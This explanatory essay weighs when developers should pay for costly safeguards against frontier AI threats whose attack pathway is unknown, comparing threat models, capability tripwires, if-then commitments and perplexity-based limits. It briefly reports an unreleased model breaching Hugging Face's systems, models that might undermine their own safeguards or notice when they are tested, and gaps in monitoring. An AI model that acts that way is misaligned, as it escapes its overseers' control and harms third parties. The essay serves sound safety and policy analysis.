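# Justifying costly safeguards against AI threats whose attack pathway is unknown

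## What it means to guard against an attack nobody can describe

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write software, carry out long tasks on their own and answer expert questions in fields like biology. Governments and the companies that build these systems worry that someone could use them to cause a catastrophe, or that a system could cause one by acting outside human control. Protection takes money and time. Sometimes the people paying for it know quite well what they are protecting against, but often they have to decide whether to pay without knowing.

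Anthropic, one of the leading developers, made a decision of this kind in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining (the first large stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, in a statement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Six weeks is a long delay in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei did not tie it to any particular attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the general reason that AI is overtaking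 people in one domain after another and developers need to slow down enough to steer.

A government can face the same problem. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines scientists who tell the head of a regulatory agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, but who cannot quantify the danger precisely. The agency can regulate now or wait for better estimates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the evidence dilemma. Acting early can lock in ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

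### Four degrees of ignorance

An attack pathway is the sequence of steps a human or AI actor would take to turn a capability into harm. The statement "We can't say which attack this safeguard would stop" can mean at least four different things about the pathway.

1. The decision-makers know the pathway, and are unsure only whether anyone will take it. The US terrorism insurance programme, for instance, has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, down to the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take this exercise as a model for thinking about AI. No such attack has ever happened, so a pathway can be known in detail without any precedent.
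2. They know the type of attack but not its steps. An AI system might help a terrorist build a biological weapon. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, that leaves open what the weapon would look like and how the terrorist would use it.
3. They know a dangerous capability but not its use. Suppose a model turns out to be extremely good at finding unknown flaws in software. Nobody can yet tell who would exploit which flaw, in whose systems, or to what end.
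4. They know only that the system is powerful. Nobody has identified a particular dangerous skill, but the system is better than its predecessors at nearly everything, and it would be odd if none of that were useful for doing harm.

The subject here is the two hard cases. In one, a capability has no known use in an attack. In the other, the only worrying thing people know about a system is its general power. These are harder than cases where people know the type of attack, because then they can at least start working out the steps.

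Other dangerous industries mostly avoid this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the standard method of estimating risk to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident. The method works if engineers can list in advance the ways the machine might fail. There is no such list for a general-purpose AI system, because it works in open-ended settings, people keep finding new uses for it, and the harm depends on attackers and their targets' defences as much as on the system.

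### Threat models, thresholds and safeguards

A threat model is a written account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and, most importantly, which obstacle AI removes. In an example that Carpenter and colleagues take from the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky, few people both know how to make a biological weapon and would want to use one. An AI system that could stand in for the expert would give that knowledge to people who want to use such a weapon. Once the threat model is written down, others can challenge it by asking whether the AI system really supplies the missing knowledge, or whether terrorists would still fail because they lack a laboratory.

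Developers do much of the threat modeling. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the common threat models among the major companies concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. An unlisted pathway is a route to harm that appears in none of the threat models a decision-maker has written down, though somebody else may know about it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, note that the petroleum industry counts a risk as "unknown" when the institution did not expect it, even if some individual did. If an attacker keeps a plan secret, the defender is no better off than if nobody had thought of it.

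A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, once reached, triggers stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares this kind of threshold with the alternatives. A threshold could be based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger, since small models can have harmful skills and large ones may lack them. It could also be based directly on risk, as when aviation regulators cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Risk would be the best guide, but nobody can yet estimate such figures reliably for AI. Capability is a compromise and the most common choice. It is still an indirect measure, because, as Jackson and colleagues insist, a capability is a source of risk and not itself a risk.

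Safeguards can also be targeted or general. A targeted safeguard blocks one described pathway, such as a filter that stops a model from answering questions about making a particular toxin. A general safeguard is meant to reduce harm from many pathways, including ones nobody has described. Examples include tighter security around model weights and releasing a model to a small group of users first. Bengio and colleagues illustrate layered defence with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, and their example also shows this difference. A vaccine typically protects against one disease or a few, while hand-washing helps against many, including some nobody has named yet. But hand-washing may do less against any one disease than a good vaccine would.

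Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and how they respond. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI systems acting autonomously. They usually centre on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place". After adding protections, a developer will commonly assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains from known and unknown causes, or write a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. These documents were voluntary at first, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws that deal with safety frameworks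 and incident reporting. California's law concerns catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

People use "uncertain" for three conditions that are worth keeping apart.

A motor insurer faces risk in the narrow sense. It does not know which of its customers will crash this year, but it knows what a crash is and roughly how many to expect. Carpenter and colleagues give the side effects of medicines as another example. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like, how much harm it does and how to count cases.

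Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of outcomes. For example, a couple deciding whether to buy a house on a low stretch of coast may disagree about how fast the sea will rise, whether the council will build a wall, and how much it would matter to lose the house in forty years. More data on past floods would settle only part of their disagreement, but they both know that the threat is flooding.

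Unawareness means never having thought of a possibility. A parent childproofs a flat, with a gate on the stairs and covers on the sockets, but never thinks of the small round battery in the remote control. Because the question never came up, the parent made no judgement about how likely the battery was to do harm. A general safeguard, such as staying in the room with the child, would have helped even against this unforeseen danger, but it would have taken far more time and effort than fitting a socket cover.

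Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI involves unawareness as well as missing probabilities. They sort catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Ordinary probability theory can't assign numbers to events nobody has imagined, because it needs a description of them first. History is a poor substitute because people tend to suppose that the worst thing on record is the worst thing possible, a habit they call the "Lucretius problem", following Nassim Taleb. They also think a team can turn unimagined events into imagined ones by writing detailed scenarios, and insurers can then try to price those events.

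Most people who worry about AI are in an awkward middle position, where they suspect there is an attack they have not thought of. The phrase "some route that is not on our list" loosely describes such an attack. One of the main disputes is whether that description is good enough to assign the attack a probability.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard costs C. It guards against an attack that would cause a loss L, and it removes a fraction r of that loss. If the chance of the attack over the period in question is p, then the expected loss without the safeguard is pL, and the safeguard saves prL on average. It pays when prL is greater than C, in other words when

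p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is low when C is small, when the safeguard works well, or when the potential loss is very large. C has to cover everything the buyer gives up, including time and the benefits lost when a product comes out late. The rule assumes that the buyer wants the lowest expected loss. People who lack probabilities can use other rules, such as the one Tokson favours, to pick the policy with the best worst case.

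An example with invented figures makes the arguments easier to compare. The possible loss is $1,000 billion, a thousand times the dollar figure in California's definition of a catastrophe, and two safeguards are for sale.

| Safeguard | Cost | What it removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $5 billion | 30% of the loss, by any route | 5 / (0.3 × 1,000), about 1.7% |
| Targeted | $1 billion | 80% of the loss, by one listed route | 1 / (0.8 × 1,000), about 0.13% |

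The general safeguard needs a chance of attack about thirteen times as high, but that 1.7% covers attacks by any route, listed or not, while the 0.13% covers only attacks by the one route on the list.

If experts put the probability of the listed route at 0.5%, the targeted safeguard is clearly worth buying, since it saves $4 billion on average and costs $1 billion. The general safeguard costs $5 billion and would save only $1.5 billion against that route. It is worth buying on its own only if unlisted pathways add roughly another 1.2 percentage points. If the buyer already has the targeted safeguard, most of the listed danger is gone, and unlisted pathways must add nearly 1.6 points. So the case for the general safeguard depends almost entirely on attacks that nobody has described.

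The result is also sensitive to the size of the loss. If the loss is $10 trillion, the general safeguard breaks even at about 0.17%. Someone who is free to imagine a larger disaster can justify nearly any expense this way, which is a fair reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the larger disaster is impossible.

### Three views

One view is that buyers need a threat model before paying for a safeguard. If they cannot work out who would do what, and by which steps, they cannot tell whether the safeguard would help, and they should spend the money on something whose benefit they can judge.

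Another view is that developers should strengthen their protections once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, or fail to rule it out, even if nobody has worked out how an attack would use it.

Collman and colleagues hold the third view, that developers should assume they have missed something important and protect against that too. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where people must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and also avoid stepping on the ones they can't yet detect.

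People on all three sides could accept the arithmetic above, but they disagree about what may go into it. They dispute whether a high score on a test of dangerous skills is strong evidence about the chance of an attack, and whether anyone can estimate the chance of an unlisted pathway well enough to compare it with 1.7%. If nobody can, they must ask whether the buyer should use a rule other than expected loss. A year of threat modelling might cut the cost of protection from $5 billion to $1 billion, or the attack might come first. The 30% is also uncertain, because nobody can test a safeguard against an attack they have not thought of. It also has to be settled whether the developer must prove the system safe or the critic must prove it dangerous, and who will pay the $5 billion.

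## The case for requiring a threat model first

Before spending $5 billion on protection against attack pathways nobody has listed, a buyer can fairly ask what the protection would stop. People who want a threat model first think somebody should answer this before anyone pays.

Proponents argue partly that a developer can't choose between safeguards without knowing which threat it wants to stop. Training a model to refuse can help if a terrorist might ask it how to make a toxin. It is nearly useless if a foreign government might steal the weights, because the thief can train the refusals away, so the money should go on security instead. Without a specific threat in mind, a developer may even choose a safeguard that does harm. Restricting a model that is very good at finding software flaws takes a tool away from criminals, but also from engineers who would have found and patched the same flaws.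 Whether the public ends up safer depends on who would have used the model, and for what.

A threat model also gives testers something to test. For example, Meta's current safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers models that could help people make biological weapons. Before releasing such a model, Meta wants it to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers try a typical collection of tricks for getting round refusals. Because Meta has given a figure, readers who think 40% is far too low can object to it. No such test exists for the 30% that the earlier example credits to the general safeguard.

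The probability assigned to unlisted routes is just as hard to check. In the same example, experts put the listed route at 0.5%, and other experts could go through that estimate step by step and say where they disagree. Someone who wants the general safeguard needs unlisted routes to add about 1.2 percentage points, but can simply say that they add two, and nobody could show whether that was right.

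A threat model also helps a developer decide when to remove a safeguard. Once doctors have a cheap antidote to a toxin, the developer can remove a filter that keeps a model from explaining that toxin. No comparable event would give the developer a reason to drop a safeguard against attacks in general. If no attack comes, supporters can say the safeguard worked and critics can say it was never needed, and any running costs continue.

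Meta (2025) made the economic side of this argument in the first version of its framework. The company started from specific disasters so that it wouldn't overstate a model's danger just because the model had a certain ability, and so that it could work on the most urgent dangers instead of spreading its effort over many theoretical ones. Meta has an interest in this conclusion because it would pay for the extra safeguards, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

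### Building a threat model for a scam

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to build a threat model. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help cause it, or they can start with something a model does well and ask who might misuse it. The Forum thinks that good threat modelling usually combines the two.

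Meta includes large-scale fraud among the outcomes it wants to prevent, so a convenient example is the long-running investment scam, in which a stranger befriends someone online for weeks before asking for money. The figures here are imaginary.

1. **Actor.** A criminal company employs 200 people to write to victims.
2. **Goal.** It wants money, so it will give up if the scams stop paying.
3. **Steps.** Its staff find likely victims, win their trust, persuade them to send money, and move the money out of reach of the police.
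4. **Bottleneck.** Winning trust takes weeks, and each employee can keep up about 20 conversations at once, or 4,000 for the whole company. If 1% of these people pay an average of $50,000, the company takes $2 million per round.
5. **What AI adds.** A model that can hold such conversations unaided might run 100,000 of them at once. At the same success rate, that would bring in $50 million.
6. **Harm.** The company's money launderers can handle only $5 million per round, so AI adds $3 million to the victims' losses, and moving the money becomes the new bottleneck.
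7. **Safeguard at the bottleneck.** The developer can look for customers who use its model to run thousands of intimate conversations, and cut them off. It should also test whether the model can help launder money, since that now limits the damage. Banks can make the laundering harder.

Someone who considered only the model's skill in conversation would have estimated the added loss at $48 million. Working through the steps lowers the estimate to $3 million and reveals a second ability to test for, unrelated to conversation.

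Meta takes a similar approach to fraud. Its experts look for the largest bottlenecks in today's scams that AI could remove and design a test for each. These bottlenecks include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help and moving funds through complicated chains of accounts.

### How developers turn threat models into rules

Meta starts by deciding which catastrophes it must prevent. It then looks for threat scenarios that could cause them and tests whether a model has the abilities those scenarios require. In 2025 it defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that this wording narrowed the thresholds. The objection is understandable, because a model arguably doesn't uniquely enable a scenario if a criminal could carry it out without the model by doing more work.

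Meta replaced that version in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). A model now counts as high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, and Meta will not release it until safeguards reduce the risk. The phrase "uniquely enable" now appears only in part of the definition of the highest risk level. The instruction for that level changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations", though both versions allow development to continue with adequate safeguards.

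To assess hacking risk, Meta first tests a model on simple puzzles, such as breaking into a single weakly defended machine. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and holds back the release until it has run more realistic tests, such as breaking into a company's whole network without setting off alarms.

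Google DeepMind bases its capability thresholds on threat models. It looks for foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets a "critical capability level" at the ability a model would need to follow one. Its testers check whether a model can do a certain thing, while Meta's check whether it would help with a certain scenario, but both tests are based on a pathway that somebody has written down. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (v3.1, 17 April 2026) adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

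OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the most explicit entry requirements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
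- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or could not prevent it once the process had begun.

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It will not release a model that crosses a threshold until sufficient safeguards are in place.

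A model might turn out to be extraordinarily good at something that nobody has connected with an attack. This ability would fail the plausibility criterion because nobody could name a pathway. At best it would become what OpenAI calls a Research Category. Staff would then develop threat models for it, work on ways to measure it, and publish summaries where feasible, but they would have no threshold at which the company must hold back a release. OpenAI does list possible responses for its existing Research Categories. For example, if a model is highly capable in a tracked area and can also undermine its own safeguards, OpenAI may require safeguards that hold up even then. But in general it responds to an unlisted pathway by paying researchers to study it until it can be listed. That costs far less than $5 billion, and it is a good response if the researchers identify the pathway before an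 attacker does.

Severe harm alone does not put a danger on the list either. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into the Research Categories in 2025, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework and handles it by investigating misuse and setting rules on how customers may use its products. The subject has since returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a heading for harmful manipulation.

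OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company used the framework to give the Astra model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI was already revising the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Putting numbers on a pathway

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) criticizes the vague terms in which people mostly describe catastrophic AI risks, and sketches step-by-step pathways for six of them. Each runs from a hazard, such as a model with knowledge of biological weapons, through an event, such as the release of a pathogen, to a consequence, such as mass casualties. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway" because "threat" suggests an attacker, and some AI disasters might not have one. The diagrams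 help people see where they could intervene but contain no probabilities.

A probabilistic risk assessment adds numbers to a threat model. Analysts estimate how many people are likely to try an attack, the chance that they complete each step if they have completed the earlier ones, and the loss if they succeed. From these estimates, they calculate the chance of an attack and the expected loss. They can then repeat the calculation without AI to see what AI contributes to the risk.

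The 0.5% in the running example could come from ten groups attempting the listed attack. With help from an unprotected model, each has a 10% chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge, then a 10% chance of building the weapon, and then a 5% chance of using it successfully. Multiplying these gives 0.05% per group, or about 0.5% for all ten. Without AI, the chance of acquiring the knowledge is 2%, and the total falls to about 0.1%. A safeguard that brought the chance of acquiring the knowledge back down to 2% would therefore remove 80% of the expected loss, which is the figure for the targeted safeguard.

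However, the total triples if the chance of building the weapon is 30% instead of 10%, and analysts may have no evidence for choosing between the two figures.

Nuclear engineers have had trouble estimating risk even with much better data. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Failure records were available for many of the parts, but a review group still concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative, and says that when developers do have numbers, these often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data.

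A threat model does less to settle how much to spend on a safeguard than its supporters might hope. But it does show which numbers matter to that decision, and people who disagree about the probability of one step in the attack at least know what evidence would change their minds.

### What AI adds to existing means

The marginal-risk test measures what an AI system adds to what people can already do. If a model only repeats what is in any university library, filtering its answers will inconvenience students but won't stop a terrorist, who can find the same information in the library. In the scam example, the marginal risk was $3 million per round, because the criminals were already stealing the first $2 million without AI.

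Most of the test's defenders are developers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Microsoft looks at what a model adds to currently available tools, including AI models whose weights anyone can download, and that Amazon looks for a "material" improvement on public research and existing tools. The Forum also gives two reasons against holding every model to a fixed historical standard. Careful companies could fall behind careless ones, and some threats grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

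A lot depends on what counts as existing means. If it includes other companies' AI models, the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger but none adds enough to set off an alarm. A related problem arises even when the models are equally capable. Suppose three companies have such models, and the chance of the listed attack stays at 0.5% as long as any one model is unprotected. Each company can truthfully say that protecting only its own model would achieve nothing, because the attacker would use another. But if all three bought the targeted safeguard, they would spend $3 billion in total and avoid an expected loss of $4 billion.

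A world without frontier AI is therefore the better baseline for deciding which dangers belong on the list. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses this baseline, and Meta has moved towards it. In 2025 Meta compared a model with existing tools and resources, which the Forum took to include other frontier models, but the 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison.

Rivals' models still matter when a company decides how much protection to adopt. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must first judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

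### Threats missing from the list

One objection to requiring a threat model first is that a list of threats contains only those its writers imagined. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Critics such as Collman, Rogero and Brewer conclude that developers should also protect against threats they have missed.

People who want a threat model first can reply that developers are free to extend the list. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and also draws on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. There is some evidence that lists grow. The Center for AI Policy, commenting on Meta's 2025 framework, found it strange that the company considered only deliberate misuse and neglected AI systems that act on their own. The 2026 version has a new section on loss of control.

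That section also applies the threat-model approach to people losing control of an AI system. Meta thinks nobody could reasonably foresee many of the catastrophes that might follow, so rather than list them, it identifies what would have to fail first: people's ability to evaluate a system before release or their ability to monitor it in operation. Many different pathways involve one of these failures, so protecting both abilities is a way to guard against catastrophes nobody has foreseen. A developer required to have a threat model can therefore still use general safeguards, but must explain how they relate to the attacks they are meant to stop.

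The reply is weaker on timing. Fourteen months passed between Meta's two versions, and AI systems improved a great deal in that time. OpenAI discovered a gap in its monitoring more abruptly in the summer of 2026, when one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every case in which its models used tools. OpenAI then extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. It estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. It also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the current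 Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI could learn from this incident because the damage was limited. But developers list dangers partly because the harm would be immediate or irreversible, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that such risks typically come with too little warning. If an unlisted pathway could lead to the same kind of harm, developers may have no evidence for listing it until an attack happens.

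## The case for acting when a capability appears

Testers may be able to detect the ability that would make an attack possible even if nobody can describe the attack in advance. For example, they can find out now whether a model discovers unknown flaws in software, but not which criminal will exploit one of those flaws or whether the victim will be a hospital or a bank. People who want developers to act when a capability appears think developers should use the evidence available, because the rest may come too late.

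One capability can also serve many attack pathways, so a safeguard can be justified before anyone knows which pathway an attacker would use. A hotel that learns a stranger has copied its master key will change the locks without first working out which room the stranger wants to enter.

In the running example, suppose a model has a skill that would be useful in twenty different attacks, each with a 0.1% chance of happening and causing the full loss of $1,000 billion. The targeted safeguard breaks even at about 0.13%, so a buyer who considered the attacks one at a time would not buy protection against any of them. But the chance that at least one happens is about 2%, which is above the general safeguard's break-even point of 1.7%. That safeguard would cost $5 billion and prevent about $6 billion in losses on average, so it is worth buying even though no single attack justifies a targeted one.

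Someone who wants a threat model first can fairly ask where the twenty and the 0.1% came from, since it is hard to count attacks that nobody has described. But the ability to find software flaws is useful against almost anything that runs software, so the number of possible attacks is unlikely to be as low as one or two.

Waiting for the capability can also save money. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next model will have the skill, and the chance of an attack is 5% if it does and zero if it doesn't. The overall chance of an attack is then 1%, so buying the general safeguard now means spending $5 billion to prevent an average of $3 billion in losses. A developer that tests the model first, and buys the safeguard only if the model has the skill, prevents the same average loss but spends an average of only $1 billion. This works only if the test detects the skill and the developer can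 put the safeguard in place before anyone misuses the model.

### How an if-then commitment works

Developers try to meet both conditions with if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

The developer first chooses a "tripwire", the term Karnofsky (2024) uses in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* for a capability that triggers stronger protection. Here the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person advice that gives them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers that call for difficult protections, since developers can adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as the risk seems even somewhat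 plausible. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion.

The developer then needs a test for the capability. Ideally, testers would give a model and basic equipment to capable people with no relevant expertise, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers can replace the weapon with a harmless germ that is about as hard to work with, but this is still slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, testers mostly asked models questions about chemistry and biology instead.

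An easy test is useful while models fail it, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to give good advice. Once models pass, the test gives little reassurance. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to show it. He thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and put the costly safeguards in place.

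Tests can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do better after the test, when someone finds a cleverer prompt or gives it more tools. Or it may do well only because it has memorised similar problems. Developers need time to build the protections, so they can't wait until a model reaches the tripwire to start.

Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 on a laboratory task, and a model at 80 could guide an amateur through making a weapon. Better prompting might add 10 points after the test, so the developer wants its protections in place by 70, which leaves a safety margin of 10 points. Scores have been rising by 10 points every three months, and the protections take six months to build, so the developer has to start building them at 50, the warning level. If progress then doubles in speed, the model will reach 90 by the time the protections are ready, unless the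 developer stops training.

Karnofsky's commitment allows a developer to release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and requires the developer to store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A developer that can't do this should neither release the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing development as a model approaches the tripwire. When Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause, but the company dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026.

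People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree to the scheme. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year thinks the commitment will soon produce strong protections, while someone who expects it in fifty years thinks the developer is agreeing to little more than some tests. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded research on AI testing, makes the same point but adds that the approach relies on accurate tests.

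### Most thresholds begin with a threat

Karnofsky's first criterion for a tripwire is that it is connected to a plausible threat model. His scheme lets the developer delay safeguards until a capability appears, but somebody has to describe a danger before the developer knows which capability to look for. Most published thresholds, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also depend on a described danger, as do some of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, so that testers can measure how much the model helps.

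A skill that nobody has connected with an attack would cross none of these thresholds. The usual if-then commitment therefore helps a developer decide when to adopt costly safeguards against listed threats, and it protects against unlisted ones only by luck or because it is broad. To act on a capability that has no threat model, a developer needs a threshold that isn't based on one.

Capability thresholds differ in how closely they are tied to a specific threat. Karnofsky's tripwire for models that can advise an amateur on weapons is tied very closely, because its definition includes the attack. He also proposes a domain threshold, which covers a whole field of skill, for models that dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. He chose it with threats in mind, but its definition names no attacker or victim. It would therefore apply to a model useful in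 attacks nobody has described, as long as those attacks depended on software flaws.

Another of Karnofsky's tripwires is the ability to automate AI research. Models that could do research on their own in many fields might create a wide range of dangers, and he uses AI research as the field to monitor. This tripwire is broader still, but it would fail if a model became dangerous in chemistry before it became good at AI research.

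A general-ability threshold is not tied to a particular threat. A developer could, for example, strengthen its protections whenever a model's average score across hundreds of unrelated tests passed a certain level. This might guard against a danger nobody had imagined, but it could also trigger expensive protections for a model that had only improved at translation, history and tax law.

Compute thresholds are even further from any threat, because they measure the arithmetic used in training rather than what the model can do. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, while it still has time to prepare, but developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026, including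 some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and many used far fewer. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, uses 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, although it also counts later rounds of training. If those rounds don't take these models over the threshold, the definition leaves out some of the most capable models in the world.

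Developers can instead agree to limit computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict how much of it companies use to make AI more capable, whatever the capability. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let a company label capabilities work as something else. Their proposal would slow the arrival of every capability, whether dangerous or useful.

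A narrow tripwire can lead a company to adopt a broad safeguard. In Karnofsky's weapons example, the tripwire is narrow, and so is the protection against users who ask for weapons advice. But securing the model's weights also protects against thieves who want the model for a purpose nobody has thought of. A company that follows his scheme would still secure the weights too late if an unlisted attack became possible before the listed one.

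### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a threshold with almost no connection to particular threats. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model has not seen and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

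loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose the text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4. The loss is the average of 0.69 and 1.39, or 1.04. The perplexity is about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower losses, so developers can limit ability by agreeing not to go below a certain loss.

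OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used some of its own internal code as the test text and kept that code out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and applying the formula to them gives the perplexities.

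| Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, in Pachocki's forecast |

Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so developers can use the loss as a warning sign even if nobody knows what those abilities are. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which he admits that he doesn't know which abilities will arrive between 0.68 and 0.70, and that "we may not be testing for them today". A developer that derives all its thresholds from threats has no way to handle abilities it isn't testing for. Pachocki also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested,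 and today's main ways of checking their alignment to get worse.

In response, Pachocki proposes that by the time anyone first uses such models, developers should have agreed on how to evaluate them and how to attack each other's safety cases for them. He also proposes that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The details would come from an industry standard that doesn't exist yet. Pachocki doesn't give a figure for the first limit or settle what the other measurements are. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is only where he expects new abilities. His one example of a sufficient advance in monitoring is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

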